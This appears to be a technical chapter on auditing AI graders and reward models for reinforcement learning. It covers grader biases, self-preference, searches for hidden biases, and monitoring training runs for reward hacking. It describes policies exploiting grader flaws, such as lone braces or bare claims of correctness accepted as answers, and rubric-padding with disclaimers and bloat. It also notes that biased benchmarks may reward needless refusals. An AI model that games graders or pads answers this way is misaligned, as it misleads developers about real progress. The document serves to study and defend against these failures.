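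But kappa can be high even when the grader misjudges a rare kind of answer. Suppose people accept half of all answers, and the grader's only mistake is to reject the good answers in that 1.6%. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.984 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.97, which looks excellent. The auditor therefore has to calculate error rates separately for each kind of prompt.

Auditing a grader on rare kinds of answer by random sampling takes a lot of labeling. If a kind makes up 1.6% of the data, a random sample needs about 1,875 answers to contain 30 of that kind on average, and about 2,500 for a 95% chance of containing at least 30. OpenAI's gold set of 518 answers would contain about eight. Listing the kinds of prompt in advance and labeling 30 answers from each takes much less work.

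Thirty answers is still a small sample. If a grader makes no mistakes on 30 answers, its true error rate could be as high as 9.5%, since a grader with that error rate would get all 30 right about one time in twenty. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers the grader passes, so only bad answers help measure it. If one answer in five is bad, a set of 30 contains about six, too few to estimate that rate well. Auditors can ask a model to write more faulty answers, but these may be easier to catch than the policy's own faults.

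A model with a strong general reputation still needs an audit. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, compares models' Elo ratings, which rank them by head-to-head contests, with the share of bad answers they reject. A high rating did not predict that a model would be good at rejecting bad answers.

Comparing the grader with human labellers can't reveal a bias that both share, and it covers only the kinds of prompt that someone thought to list.

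### Step 2: Editing one feature at a time

A grader may give long answers higher marks because it is biased toward length or because those answers are better. To separate these explanations, the auditor makes a paired edit, which changes one feature of an answer, such as length, while keeping the content the same. The grader then marks both versions. If the grader chooses between two answers instead, the auditor counts how often the edit reverses its choice.

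*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses people's judgements twice in this process. Its method looks for possible biases in cases where the grader disagreed with people. It then measures how strong each bias is by editing cases where they had agreed, so a reversal moves the grader away from the human verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, drew on 1,830 cases in which people were unanimous and the grader disagreed. They tested five features of presentation:

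| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than the average grader, reversing its choice in 39.4% of cases. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time.

Interpreting a reversal rate requires a baseline, because a grader may also reverse its choice after a neutral paraphrase or on a second reading of the same text. If GPT-4o reversed 10% of its choices after neutral rewrites, we could attribute only about 29 of those 39 points to the list format. Turning prose into a "comprehensive" list without adding content is also hard, and if the rewrites did add content, some of the reversals would be justified.

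*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a separate paper from the study of combined graders mentioned earlier, instead uses test pairs with equal content, where only one version has a given feature. An unbiased grader should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with the feature minus the share in which it prefers the version without it. A score of +1 means the grader always prefers the feature, and 0 means it has no overall preference. The table gives the scores for formatting (headings and bullet points against plain prose) and length (filler added to one version).

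| Grader | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The order of the two answers, a well-known problem in earlier graders, hardly mattered. No score for it exceeded 0.04.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four graders 73–97%. The sample is too small to give an exact figure, but most of the graders chose the formatted version much more often than the people did. To check the results on length, Soumik used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was incomplete. All five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude's slight preference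 for shorter answers does not come from failing to notice missing content.

GPT-4o looks almost neutral in Soumik's tests, but its verdicts change often in those of *Auditing the Judge*. One likely reason is that opposite preferences cancel out in the bias score, while a reversal rate counts changes in both directions. A grader that chose the longer answer in 48% of pairs and the shorter one in 52% would score −0.04 without ever calling a tie. Auditors should report both the number of reversals and their direction, because a grader that favors longer answers on one kind of question and shorter ones on another can train the policy to do both.

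In all these tests, the grader chooses between answers. If the grader will give scores in training, the auditor can measure how much a feature changes the score on average, which is the undeserved bonus $b$ in the earlier calculations. Suppose headings raise the score by 0.05 on average. At an optimization strength of 10, and with all else equal, the share of answers with headings would rise from 10% to about 16%.

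Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that choosing a score from a rubric works like a multiple-choice question, and that graders favour options at particular places in the list. An audit of a grader that uses a rubric should also test for this bias, which is easy to do by editing the grader's instructions to list the scores from high to low instead of low to high.

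### Changing the grader's prompt

Soumik also compared nine ways to reduce bias. In position swapping, the grader compares the answers twice in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts differ. Another method has the grader reason step by step before deciding. A combined method uses position swapping, reasoning and a rubric.

On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public collection with human verdicts, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. No method clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

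The combined method improved Claude's agreement with people the most, but it also slightly increased Claude's preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49 but improved agreement less. An auditor who repeated only the comparison with people would choose the combined method and pass a larger formatting bonus on to the policy. The auditor therefore has to run the paired edits again after any change to the prompt.

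Position swapping also did harm on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Training produces answers like this if the policy learns to make them look better than they are. Swapping turned correct verdicts into ties, so agreement with the correct verdict fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, raised Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%.

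Developers can also address formatting without changing the prompt by converting all answers to the same format before grading, as Soumik recommends. The policy then gets no reward for formatting, useful or not, so developers who care about layout have to reward it separately.

### Self-preference

Graders may also favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers of equal quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had two other graders, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

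Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. Yang and colleagues calculated

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{chooses own answer}) - P_0$$

where $P_0$ is a baseline from comparisons that exclude the model's own answers. Subtracting it is meant to remove the effects of answer order and of general tastes in style. They also required each model to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores were 2.5 points or more apart. Without this requirement, a model that chose at random would appear perfectly fair.

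More capable models were not generally less biased, and on some measures they were more biased. Some could tell good answers from bad ones very well but still strongly favoured their own. When Yang and colleagues had the models compare answers on one quality at a time, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

The results depend on the two graders, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini, that decided which answers were equal. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and they agreed with the graders on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher. If both graders undervalue some quality, a model that correctly rewards it in its own answers will look biased.

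In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so the grader can't favour one model's answers over another's. It can still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own output, and training would then move the policy toward the grader's style. A policy that grades itself, as DeepSeek-V4 does, would be rewarded for what it already tends to write.

### Social bias

Paired edits can also test for bias against groups of people. The auditor changes only a name, a dialect or a political party. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) uses controlled edits to measure 12 types of bias, including gender and race. Most of the graders in the study were susceptible to many of the 12, and even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

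Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxicity in a public set of online comments. Such classifiers are similar to the moderation models that developers use to filter training data. They found ten surface patterns that affected the classifiers' verdicts, six of which involved words for demographic groups. The classifiers had partly learned to treat the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity.

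RoBERTa did better than BERT on a language reasoning task but worse here. On the group of comments it handled worst, its accuracy was 55.7%, against 59.0% for BERT. One method of correcting the problem made BERT less likely to flag harmless comments that mentioned a group, but more likely to miss toxic comments aimed at that group. Correcting a safety grader with the same bias would involve the same trade-off, so an auditor should measure both errors for each group.

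The effect of such a bias on the policy depends on whether the feature appears in the answer or the prompt. If a grader penalises answers written in a certain dialect, the policy learns to avoid writing it. If the grader instead gives lower scores whenever the user writes in that dialect, the penalty has no effect in GRPO as long as every answer to the prompt loses the same amount. The bias does harm if it changes how the answers rank, for example by making a refusal score higher than a helpful reply. A paired edit should therefore include several answers to each version of the prompt, so that the auditor can see whether their ranking changes.

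Ravuru and Srivastava tested the classifiers' verdicts but did not train a policy on them. To trace a social bias from the grader into a policy, researchers would have to train one policy on the biased grader and another on a corrected copy of it, then compare how the two policies respond to matched prompts.

### Step 3: Searching for unsuspected biases

A paired edit can test only for a bias that someone already suspects. Several new tools use a model to propose biases to test. *BiasScope* (2026), for example, uses a teacher model to insert known biases into a set of answers, looks for further biases in how the grader's judgments change, and then checks those candidates.

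*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer reads two answers to the same prompt, one with a higher score, and suggests which feature the reward model scored more highly, such as confident wording. The researchers then test the suggestion with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Explanations that pass both tests become training examples for the explainer.

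If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. For one reward model, explanations built from a fixed list of features passed 21% of the time, GPT-4o's 36%, and the best trained explainer's 48%. The trained explainers' explanations passed less than half the time on all three reward models that He and colleagues tested. They can therefore suggest what to investigate, but an auditor still has to check them.

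He and colleagues then applied the tool to 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. After testing and grouping the explanations, they listed six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the same point
- formal or technical wording that makes an answer seem expert
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- more decisive wording than the evidence supports
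- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem well calibrated

A grader's bias toward unsupported statements of uncertainty would be easy to miss, because honest ones are desirable. In the paper's example, a rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction, although nothing in the question supports that figure. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to invent error margins.

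The researchers also used the six biases to correct the reward model before training any policy on it. They inserted the features into answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the biases added only about 2.5 points.

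UNMASK, the tool that found the group words in the toxicity classifiers, searches the data for surface patterns that tend to occur with a particular label. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false, such as a check for more than five list items. The tool runs these programs on thousands of examples and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label both there and in a second part of the data. It then edits each remaining pattern out of some examples to see whether a trained model changes its prediction.

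The final test matters because a model may not rely on a pattern, even one that is strong in its data. UNMASK found ten patterns in a task where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a pattern that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. The edits were mostly sound, since 94 of the 100 checked by hand left the correct label unchanged.

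Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. They tested no reward models, so the results describe the benchmark and not a grader's bias. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of carrying one of the two labels, presumably "preferred". In questions about whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, and these predicted rejection. In the factual questions, section headings helped predict the label. Part of a grader's benchmark score could therefore come from recognising apologies and counting headings. If a developer chose the grader for that score, it might reward needless refusals in training.

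Each of these tools can miss some of a grader's errors. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes a slant in the choice of facts. RewardExplainer compares two answers to the same prompt, so it would struggle to find a kind of question on which the grader rejects every good answer, as with the former-state capitals. *Auditing the Judge* examines where the grader disagrees with people, which could reveal that error, but only if the labelled set included such questions.

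### Step 4: Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

An audit may turn up dozens of flaws, and developers need to know which ones to fix first. The obvious choice is the flaw with the highest false-positive rate. But a policy can't exploit an answer it never writes, as the covariance theorem also implies. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose ranking flaws by exposure:

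$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy writes the pattern} \times \text{how often the grader accepts it}$$

Multiplying this by the number of answers per training step gives the number of undeserved rewards per step when training starts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the grader accepts 61% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time earns 1.2. If a pattern becomes a habit after about 300 rewards, the first takes 96 steps and the second takes 260. In practice both would take fewer steps, since each reward makes the pattern more frequent.

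Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. The graders saw the model's answer and the correct one and decided whether they matched. Earlier research had shown that such graders sometimes accept text that contains no answer. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each grader accepted 14 patterns of such text on 471 problems. The patterns included a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:", and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

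Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers contained one of the patterns, so even a grader that accepted them all would have rewarded them less than 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares among three versions of the policy to test the same grader on policies that used each pattern at different rates.

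The main experiment had 36 training runs of 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, neither was true.

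The false-positive rate alone did nearly as well as exposure on the simpler question of whether a pattern gets exploited at all. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern are picked at random, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 93.7% of the time. Developers who can't sample the policy can therefore still learn a lot from the grader's error rates.

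A grader's accuracy on normal answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One grader was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate grader accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. An accuracy test on normal answers would not reveal this difference because it contains almost no lone braces.

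In six further runs, the researchers inserted only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the range that exposure predicted, but earlier than the central estimate.

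### Why hard problems are riskier

Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. All the exploitation in the main experiment happened on hard problems, in 12 of the 21 runs where the policy had been taught the patterns. None happened in the 12 runs on easy problems.

GRPO explains much of this. If a grader accepts a share $q$ of answers, an accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of

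$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage is 1.9 when the grader accepts about 20% of answers, as it did on hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, as it did on easy ones. A trick that succeeds where honest attempts mostly fail therefore gets a much larger reward.

Rejected answers get a negative advantage, and a pattern's average result depends on both. Let $f$ be the share of a pattern's answers that the grader accepts. Leaving aside the small correction for group size, its average advantage is

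$$\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Training reinforces a pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. The pattern with a 61% acceptance rate averages about +1.0 on the hard problems but −0.06 on the easy ones, where training would slowly remove it. The pattern with a 90% acceptance rate averages above zero on both. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. An auditor should calculate exposure separately for hard and easy prompts and compare each false-positive rate with the grader's usual acceptance rate.

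### Fixing one flaw and meeting the next

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern later took over, even though its exposure had been low. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the usual acceptance rate rises to that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the grader accepts more often can still gain. In the worked example, the pattern with a 61% acceptance rate would probably take over first, and the pattern with a 90% rate could then replace it if the policy was still producing it. Developers who plan a long training run should therefore fix the flaws with the highest false-positive rates as well as those with the highest exposure.

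Blocking one trick is not enough to stop reward hacking. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, a different one replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs. It was wrong in the run where the pattern it predicted had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% for the policy's answers overall.

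Sampling the policy takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers for each set of problems, about 5% of the number produced in one training run. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. To reach that level, even a pattern that the grader always accepted would have to appear in about 0.75% of the policy's answers, or about 30 in a sample of 4,000.

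These results may not apply well to larger systems. They come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, one kind of task and 14 patterns that other researchers had already found. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to occur by accident. The three runs without inserted patterns showed no exploitation. A more capable policy could also find tricks that no one has listed, and an auditor can't use exposure to rank a pattern they haven't thought to measure.

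Newer graders have fewer of these flaws, but a single flaw can be enough for a policy to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems. xVerify, a much smaller model built to check answers, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

### Google's guidance and panels of graders

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing graders. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking that the grader gives the same answer a consistent score, measuring its agreement with experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using more than one grader.

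The consistency check is worth adding to the four steps above because it takes little effort and can reveal an ambiguous rubric. It can't detect bias, because a grader that accepts a lone brace every time is perfectly consistent. Google's second recommendation matches step 1, including the warning that a lenient grader can look accurate when most test answers are good. According to Lagonsin, Google also warns about graders that favour long answers or related models. But the three parts of Google's advice don't include paired edits, a search for unknown biases or a check of what a policy tends to write. The advice is for companies that use graders to evaluate finished systems. Those systems don't learn from the scores, so exposure matters less.

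Google suggests two ways to use several graders. The first is to give each grader a single criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. A similar method reduced self-preference in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. The second is to run at least two models on the same answer and compare their verdicts.

Because a panel helps only when its members' errors differ, Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to graders whose verdicts are highly correlated. A standard formula shows how much such correlation matters. If $n$ graders have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent graders would:

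$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five graders with a correlation of $\rho = 0.7$ are worth only about 1.3 independent ones. Adding more would barely help, since the equivalent number of independent graders cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.4. This is consistent with the training runs in which a majority vote of five graders still taught the models to refuse to name the capitals of former states.

A small amount of human labelling can reduce grading errors more than a large panel of models can. AICET used a few human-labelled datasets to estimate and correct the graders' errors. With five such datasets, the largest remaining error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

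## Checking during training whether higher scores mean better answers

Checking the grader before training is not enough, because training changes the policy's answers. Developers usually watch the average reward, but it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the grader. They need a separate assessment of the same answers to tell which is happening.

The basic check uses a fixed set of test prompts held out of training. Every few dozen training steps, the current policy answers them, and the training grader and a reference panel of stronger graders both score the answers. The panel's scores never enter the reward. If both scores rise, the policy is probably getting better at meeting the criteria. If the training grader's score rises while the panel's stays flat or falls, the policy is learning to get higher scores from the training grader without meeting the criteria better.

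### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran this check on four training runs. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and rubric rewards on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed with it on 92.1% in each subject.

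All the graders worked from the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between their scores comes from how they judged the answers. But a lenient grader's scores are too high from the start, before the policy has learned to exploit anything. The researchers therefore looked only at new credit. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

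$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt. The weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the first, unanimously rejects the second, and splits two to one against the third. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 50%.

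| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the new credit, though not necessarily two-thirds of the total reward. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so some criteria gain credit, lose it and gain it again by chance. Once real progress slows, these borderline cases make up more of the new credit, which may explain part of the rise in the rejected share.

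The panel's own scores don't have this problem, and they also show that progress stopped. In the same run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept climbing. Training with the weak grader still improved the policy at first, but the second half of training either didn't help or did slight harm.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They say this drop was 25% of the gain, but it was about 19% by their figures. The model trained with the strong grader scored 0.316 at step 450, close to its peak.

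Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three recurring grader errors

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and described in one sentence why the grader was wrong. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

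| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Lists the signs of a stroke and tells the reader to call an ambulance | Lists the signs but doesn't mention an ambulance |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against flu | "Flu is a viral infection, so rest and drink plenty of fluids" |
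| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Warns that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys | "Ibuprofen can have side effects" |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The most common error was giving credit for a partly met criterion, even though the instructions for every grader explicitly required all parts to be met. Rubric writers might prevent many such errors by splitting compound criteria into separate statements, as OpenAI did with its narrow propositions, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

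### When the rubric leaves something out

Even perfect grading helps only if meeting the criteria makes an answer good. To test this, the researchers compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

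The graders without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of reward criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

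It is much easier for rubric writers to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. A policy that adds relevant-sounding material therefore gains credit with little risk of a penalty. Longer answers also contained more false claims. But among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria did not have a higher proportion of false claims, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

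The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect the longer answers, because the rating scale counted errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. The researchers also told the graders to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No doctors judged these comparisons, so the 78.4% partly depends on the researchers' scoring instructions. Some users might prefer the more complete answers. Still, the fall of almost three points in conciseness is large, and all three graders rated the trained model lower overall.

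Training with a stronger grader reduced the decline in answer quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A panel that marks only against the rubric would miss this kind of failure, so it should also compare some answers without the rubric.

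### A check that needs no panel

Having three leading models mark hundreds of answers every 25 steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each check, the policy answers the test prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. For each answer, $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are its average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word) in the two situations. The gap is the average, over ten answers to each of 300 prompts, of

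$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative. If an answer's log-probability averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3, and each token is on average $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, times as likely without the rubric. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's answers get closer to what it would write if it could see the rubric.

This is a useful target because the policy writes much better answers, by the panel's standard, when it has the rubric. Before training, the model already scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The policy's score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the run with the weak grader, so the target did not get worse.

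In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak graders, $\Delta$ levelled off or reversed partway through training, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer without a panel could have used that change in $\Delta$ as a signal to stop, though the benefit would have been modest. In the medical runs with the weak grader and three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training grader's score.

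The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how close the policy is to following the rubric unprompted. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, but the graders without rubrics preferred the original model.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a warning came early or late. Wang and colleagues created CHERRL, a test environment where they know when hacking began, and used it for the planted-bonus experiments described earlier. In the main runs, one grader gave each answer a clean score, and a second added 0.5 if the answer showed the chosen feature.

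The average gap between the total score and the clean score therefore shows how common the feature is. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers have it. The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step at which this gap and the feature's share of the highest-scoring answers each pass a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and took the step that came up most often. For each of the six runs with hacking, the table gives that step and the range across all 12 pairs.

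| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
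| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. It is calculated from answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. With a ratio of 0.53, a feature found in 10% of poor answers would appear in about 5.6% of good ones.

The policy generally exploited features with higher ratios sooner. If a feature often accompanies good work, the clean part of the reward already makes it more common, so more groups of answers contain it and the bonus has more chances to reinforce it. The audit's exposure measure doesn't account for this effect.

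The evidence for this explanation is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report that the relation also holds with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but of the two biases they tested at those sizes, the one with the lower odds ratio started earlier. With a bonus of 0.3, the word bias had a ratio of 0.79 and started at step 133, while the format bias had a ratio of 0.88 and started at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the word bias had a ratio of 0.87 and started at step 70, while the format bias had a ratio of 0.95 and started at step 262. The format bias may have started later because the format was hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time.

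The clean score also comes from an AI grader, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers used the same rubrics to mark a sample of answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close enough to follow broad trends, but the check was small and was not independent of the project.

Hacking also made the models worse at the task. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the one trained on the clean score and 31.7 for the untrained model. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI grader compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained on the clean score 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the tricks also earned higher scores from the benchmark's grader. A general benchmark graded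 by AI may therefore fail to reveal reward hacking.

### An AI agent that reads training logs

Developers can't see a clean score in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to find hacking without one. The agent receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each training step. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trick the policy may have learned, and runs small programs to count how often the trick appears. Then it narrows the search to the steps where the trick became common.

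The better of two versions of the agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the format run, where hacking spread so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range. General coding agents based on Claude or Qwen also detected hacking in every run, but with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which looked at three answers from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores did not help. A friendly closing phrase looks normal in a single answer, and the trick becomes obvious only when the phrase starts appearing everywhere.

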